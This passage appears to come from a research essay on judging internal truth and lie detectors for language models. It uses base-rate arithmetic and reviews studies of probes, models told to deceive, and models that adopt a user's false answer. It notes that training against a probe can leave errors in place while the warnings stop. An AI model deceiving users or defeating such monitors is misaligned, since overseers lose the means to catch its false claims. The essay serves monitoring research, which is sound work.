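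This made the probe a worse error detector. After the user argued for a false answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while P(True)'s stayed at about 0.86. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so the model had evidently adopted the wrong answer without rating it as true.

The evidence about the probe comes mostly from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. On questions the probe had not seen in training, its score still rose for persistent errors by about 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.12 to 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, but it did not rise reliably in the other four models tested. Tran also reports that neither of his two preregistered hypotheses held up, so this part of the study is exploratory.

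Tran's results show that researchers can't substitute one signal for another. Tran also concludes that the signals can't all estimate a single underlying confidence, which goes a little too far, because each could reflect the same belief along with other influences. For example, likelihood rises when a model repeats an answer that is already in the conversation, since repeated text is easy to predict.

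They also bear on how stable a belief should be over time, a question that Herrmann and Levinstein left open. A user who asks again provides no new information about the facts, so a belief should stay roughly the same. By that test, P(True) behaves more like a belief than the probe's output does.

Tran looked separately at 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again. Asking up to three more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. This fits the idea that correcting these errors requires information the model lacks, which neither another attempt nor a push toward "correct" would provide.

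Tran ran no steering experiments but describes two other studies from 2026 that did. Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later give or withhold an answer than of whether the answer was correct. In Gemma models, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often they withheld answers. The models therefore seem to use this state, although calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness better. Miao and Ungar found that the direction behind stated confidence was nearly at right angles to an accuracy probe's direction, then used steering to bring stated confidence closer to the probe's score. Ying and colleagues showed that an angle near 90 degrees is weak evidence on its own, but both studies suggest that a model doesn't necessarily rely on the best error signal when it reports its confidence.

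### Detecting an error without reading a belief

We need evidence that a model uses the state a probe reads before we can say that the probe reads the model's beliefs, but we don't need it to use the probe to detect errors. Similarly, the Coriolis meter's $L$ reveals faults even though the meter doesn't use it to calculate the flow.

Rathmayr and colleagues' observer model is an even clearer example. A probe on its activations detected unsupported claims in text that other models wrote. Those models can't have used the observer's activations.

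Showing that a model uses an internal state is also not enough to show that the state is a belief. Token probabilities determine what the model writes, so they would pass any test of whether the model uses them. But they also depend on how an answer is worded, so they are a poor measure of whether the model believes a claim.

Detecting a lie requires reading what the model believes. To show that a model named Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia while believing it was Riyadh, a researcher needs evidence that "Riyadh" guides what the model does elsewhere, for example when it plans a trip to the capital. Cooney and colleagues had this kind of evidence for a model that denied making an assumption about the user's gender but relied on it when translating.

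An error detector may also stop working sooner if the model doesn't use the state that the probe reads. Nothing in further training would preserve a state that doesn't affect the model's output, so the state could change or disappear without any visible change in the answers. The risk is greater if a developer trains the model to lower the probe's score, because training could change an unused state without affecting anything else. The probe would then stop giving warnings while the model continued to make errors.

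## How much should a reading change confidence in a claim?

An error detector can be useful whether or not it reads a model's beliefs. But a high AUROC isn't enough to determine how likely a flagged claim is to be false, because that also depends on the base rate of false claims and on the kinds of errors the detector misses.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. A model makes 1,000 claims about a subject it knows well, and 50 of them are false. The detector flags 40 of the false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones, so only about 30% of the flagged claims are false. Of the 865 unflagged claims, 10 are false, or about 1.2%. On a harder subject, where 300 of 1,000 claims are false, the same detection rates would make about 77% of flagged claims and 8.7% of unflagged claims false.

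| Base rate | Flagged claims that are false | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% |

A flagged claim about the easy subject is therefore still probably true, while a flagged claim about the harder one is probably false.

The calculation is simpler with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{false after a flag})}{P(\text{true after a flag})} = \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} \times \frac{0.80}{0.10}$$

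A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 8, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19 before the flag and 8 to 19 after it. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22.

This detector is better than most real ones. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93. The next table applies the same assumption to other AUROCs, with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a base rate of 30%.

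| AUROC | False claims caught | Flagged claims that are false | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 18% | 43% | 28% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 56% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 67% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 75% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 79% | 7% |

Real scores don't exactly follow the idealized curves behind the table, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, when a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 doesn't flag a claim, the chance that the claim is false falls only from 30% to 25%.

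The probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on an observer model show the effect of base rates in real data. Their F1 score, which combines the share of faulty responses that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.763 over all responses. It was only about 0.40 for each of two writers whose responses contained unsupported material roughly 10% of the time. F1 falls as the base rate falls, even if the detector stays the same. The detector in the example would score 0.84 if half of the claims were false and 0.59 if a tenth were. But part of the drop to 0.40 is probably due to worse detection, because the probe also had a lower AUROC on GPT-4's responses than on those of weaker models.

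Many probes output a probability instead of a flag, but this probability depends on the base rate of false claims in the training data. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of true and false claims gives a claim an 80% chance of being false, or odds of 4 to 1. On a subject where only 5% of claims are false, the odds should be 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. To make this correction, a developer has to check a sample of claims on the new subject to estimate its base rate. Even on familiar kinds of tasks, the probabilities can be somewhat off. Rathmayr and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.121 on their worst task.

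### When most of the misses are of one kind

So far, the arithmetic has treated all false claims as equally easy to catch. Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't, because internal signals detect guesses about obscure people much better than wrong associations about famous ones. Suppose that the base rate is 30% and that half of the errors are easy to catch and half are hard. The detector catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and it still flags 10% of true claims. (These figures are illustrative too.)

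| Claims | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, easy to catch | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| False, hard to catch | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| True | 700 | 70 | 630 |

Now 18% of unflagged claims (135 of 765) are false, about twice the earlier share. Hard errors make up 120 of those 135 false claims (89%).

A developer could easily miss this. If only one in seven errors in a test were hard, the same detector would catch 80% of the test's errors, and the developer would report that figure. For a user whose questions led to equal numbers of easy and hard errors, the detector would catch 55%. The mix of errors could change just because users ask about different people. In Cheang and colleagues' data, wrong associations made up nearly twice as large a share of errors about the best-known people as of all errors.

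The detection rates in the example are also not far from what those researchers measured. Their AUROC was 0.93 for guesses and 0.69 for wrong associations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to catching 79% of guesses and 28% of wrong associations at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Flags are still useful for deciding which claims to check. With the original detector and a base rate of 5%, somebody who checked only the 135 flagged claims out of 1,000 would find 40 of the 50 errors. In the example with hard errors, checking the 235 flagged claims would find 165 of the 300 errors. Some errors would remain among the unflagged claims in both cases, so it would be a mistake to treat those claims as verified.

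### One cause behind the claim and the signal

When a model makes a claim and a reading of its internal states doesn't flag the claim as false, their agreement is strong evidence for the claim only if the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Ian Hacking's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a pattern of dots called dense bodies, which biologists see in cells through ordinary, fluorescence, electron and other microscopes. These instruments work on different physical principles and have different errors, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

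A model's claim and its internal signals are not independent, because both come from weights shaped by the same training text. If that text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago, the association that leads the model to wrongly say he was born there can also keep the signals from flagging the error.

For the same reason, adding a second internal signal may help less than expected. Suppose someone runs another detector on the 765 unflagged claims in the last example. It detects easy and hard errors at the same rates as the first, and within each kind of error, the two detectors' misses are unrelated. On average, it leaves 1.5 easy errors, 96 hard errors and 567 true claims unflagged. A claim that passes both detectors is still false about 15% of the time, compared with 18% after one.

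Now suppose the reader looks up the 765 claims in a reference work instead. The reference work catches 55% of errors, the same overall share as the detector, but it catches easy and hard errors equally well. It also wrongly contradicts 10% of true claims. A claim that passes both checks is false about 10% of the time. The reference work helps more because the errors that are hard for the detector to catch are no harder than others to catch by looking them up.

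Another language model is a less independent check, since it probably learned from many of the same web pages. Even a web search is not independent of the claim if it leads to the page that misinformed the model.

### A test signal and the real one

How far can a developer trust a detector that has passed its tests? Physicists and sociologists argued over a similar question after the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves. Six other experiments found none, and nobody had a known gravitational wave to test the detectors with.

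The sociologist Harry Collins calls the resulting problem the "experimenters' regress". Physicists judge whether a result is correct by whether the apparatus works, but they judge whether the apparatus works by whether it produces correct results. Collins argues that they can't escape this circle by calibrating the apparatus with a surrogate, an artificial signal that stands in for the real one. In his account, the scientific community settled the matter by negotiation, and career and social interests played a part.

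Allan Franklin, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result. Weber's critics sent sound pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could his critics when they used his method of analysis. Weber suggested that these surrogate pulses were unlike the real signal, because real waves produced longer pulses than expected, which his method would be better at finding. But the critics also applied his method to their own data and searched specifically for long pulses, and still found nothing.

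A programming error had also created false coincidences between Weber's two detectors, and he reported coincidences in data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. Franklin concedes that the physicists followed no formal rule, but he considers their judgment reasonable.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that this case is unusual. In most experiments, the surrogate is clearly adequate, and where it isn't, physicists work hard to show that it is. Collins himself accepts that some cases are easy. One scientist struggled to copy a type of laser, but everyone agreed on how to tell whether the copy worked, because a working one could vaporize concrete.

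Franklin seems to be right about Weber. But the critics had to deal with the possibility of longer pulses, which shows how much depends on the surrogate resembling the real signal. Testing a truth detector on claims that somebody can look up is closer to the laser case. A developer who uses the detector on claims that nobody can check has to argue that they resemble the claims in the test.

Prepared true and false sentences can be a poor substitute for a model's own claims. *PARALLAX* reports a test on HaluEval, a popular collection of correct and false answers. The test scored each answer by how similar its wording was to that of a reference answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to a model's internal states. A detector in use would not have the reference answer, so the result doesn't prove that any probe succeeded by recognizing wording. But it does mean that the false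 answers in HaluEval differ from the correct ones in ways unrelated to a model's uncertainty.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a probe that scores the risk of a false claim at every token as a model writes, using activations from three layers. With the larger of the two main models tested, the probe's average AUROC was 0.80 on six collections of existing responses and 0.73 on the model's own answers to seven other sets of questions. With the smaller model, the averages were 0.78 and 0.68. The two tests also used different questions, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the source of the text.

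DRIFT, a probe from earlier work, matched SingProbe's average AUROC of 0.80 on the existing responses with the larger model, but on the model's own answers it averaged only 0.65, compared with SingProbe's 0.73. A developer who tested the two detectors only on the existing responses would have seen no difference. SingProbe's scores on the model's own answers ranged from 0.49 on a set of reasoning tasks to 0.86 on questions about supplied passages.

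The researchers scored the detectors on the model's own answers by having another language model compare those answers with reference answers. A probe trained on correct and false claims depends on such outside checks even for training, because they supply its labels. It can extend the results of those checks to similar claims that nobody has looked up, but it can't replace them. Methods such as Contrast-Consistent Search and semantic entropy probes train without correctness labels, but measuring how often they are right still requires labelled claims.

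### Judging the signals by the five requirements

The comparison with flow meters and other instruments led to five requirements for a self-diagnostic. Neither token probabilities nor probes currently meet all of them.

| Requirement | Token probabilities | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to the fault | Yes for guesses, hardly for confident errors | Yes for guesses, weakly for confident errors |
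| It does not respond to the quantity measured | No | Not reliably |
| Its makers calibrated it on faults that occur in use | Possible, but uncommon | Possible, but uncommon |
| They state the range in which it is valid | Seldom | In part |
| They know what it misses, and somebody checks from outside | In part, without routine checks | In part, without routine checks |

Output confidence and probes both detect a lack of relevant knowledge fairly well, but they miss many false claims. Neither signal is better in every setting. Output confidence mostly did better on the short trivia answers in *Detection Without Correction*, and probes did better on the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested.

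In a language model, the content of the claim is the closest counterpart to the flow in a flow meter. A good self-diagnostic should give the same reading for "Paris is in France" and "Maseru is in Lesotho" if the model knows both facts equally well. Token probabilities can't meet this requirement, because they also depend on how many good ways there are to word the fact.

Probes can also respond to content, but researchers can test for this one property at a time. Rathmayr and colleagues tested for length. Response length alone detected unsupported material with an AUROC of 0.664, so their probe might have been measuring mostly length. But when they compared only responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC barely fell, from 0.894 to 0.881. Other probes have failed such tests for negation and for the format of the source material, so passing a test for one property is little evidence that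 a probe will pass for another.

Developers could calibrate either signal on real errors, but they would have to sample claims from ordinary conversations and have people check them. Among the studies covered here, Obeso and colleagues came closest to doing this for probes, though their requests encouraged errors and another language model labeled the claims.

A probe's validity depends on its technical setup as well as its subject. Rathmayr and colleagues warn that each of their probes works with only one observer model, one layer and one numeric precision (how finely the computer rounds numbers). A company that updates its model or uses coarser rounding to save memory should therefore retrain the probe or at least test it again.

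*Detection Without Correction* also reports that models with fewer than 400 million weights have no usable signal in their activations. But this claim doesn't fit the paper's results well, since the probe did about as well on the smallest model as on the largest.

Both signals tend to miss at least one important kind of error, and nobody seems to have measured how common it is when people use a current model. A developer could estimate this by checking a random sample of unflagged claims, since checking only flagged claims would never reveal the missed errors. If the developer in the earlier example believed that the detector caught 80% of errors, they would expect about nine false claims in a sample of 100. If easy and hard errors were equally common, there would be about 18.

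### What activations add to the transcript

The requirements apply to anyone who reads the signals, but outside auditors first need access to those signals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this access helps detect lies in four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

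In the training data, a user asks whether a statement from Azaria and Mitchell's collection is true or false. A separate instruction tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. This definition leaves out sincere errors and confabulations.

The researchers gave a small neural network more and more information, but never the instruction itself:

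1. the text of the question and the reply
2. a summary of the reply's log probabilities
3. activations from the layer nearest the output
4. activations from five layers further back, added one at a time

Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. More training data only partly made up for a lack of activations. The network reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer.

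Full access helped more with Mistral than with Gemma. From the text alone, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, and full access added 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. An auditor who had tested only one of these models would have misjudged how much the other's activations would help.

However, the comparison puts the text at a disadvantage, because the researchers represented it by compressed counts of its tokens, which discard word order. In Cooney and colleagues' study, a language model that read the whole transcript detected trained lies better than the probes did, though it could also read the reasoning of the model it was judging. The gain of 0.13 is therefore the improvement over a simple text classifier, and activations may add less to a careful reading of the transcript.

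The networks also did much worse on new kinds of lies. With all the activations and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data but 0.67 on others. If we assume that the scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, and that the false-alarm rate is again 10%, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by almost 10 for the kind in the training data and by about 2.5 for other kinds.

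More access made the results worse on one kind of lie, in which the model chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. The AUROC was highest when the network had only the text and log probabilities. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, it was close to chance for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Goyal and colleagues suggest that the network learned details of the training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. If so, more activations and transcripts would make it better at recognizing those details but not at recognizing lies in general.

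### Monitors in use

No developer appears to have published results from a probe that monitors false claims in real users' conversations, though companies may run such probes without reporting on them. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes software that is ready for this use. The software works with two common programs for running language models, includes probes for 29 open-weight models, and adds less than 0.5% to the time between tokens. However, the report's results for false claims come from benchmarks rather than users' conversations.

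Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. The best arrangement used the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low and sent the other 8% of cases to a language model. This had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

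A monitor for false claims could similarly send doubtful claims to a search engine. It would still miss confident errors that scored as low as true claims, so the developer would also need to check some of the claims the probe passed.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, uses truth probes to train a model instead of monitoring it. The probes pick out factual claims in long answers, classify them as true or false, and assess whether the model has successfully corrected or withdrawn the false ones. The probes' scores then determine the model's rewards. Goodfire's *Large Language Models*, a summary of the company's research, reports that this training reduced hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B by 58% without lowering its benchmark performance.

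Training a model against a probe can stop the probe from detecting false claims, so a better probe score after training isn't enough to show that the model makes fewer of them. Showing that requires counting the false claims without using the probe.
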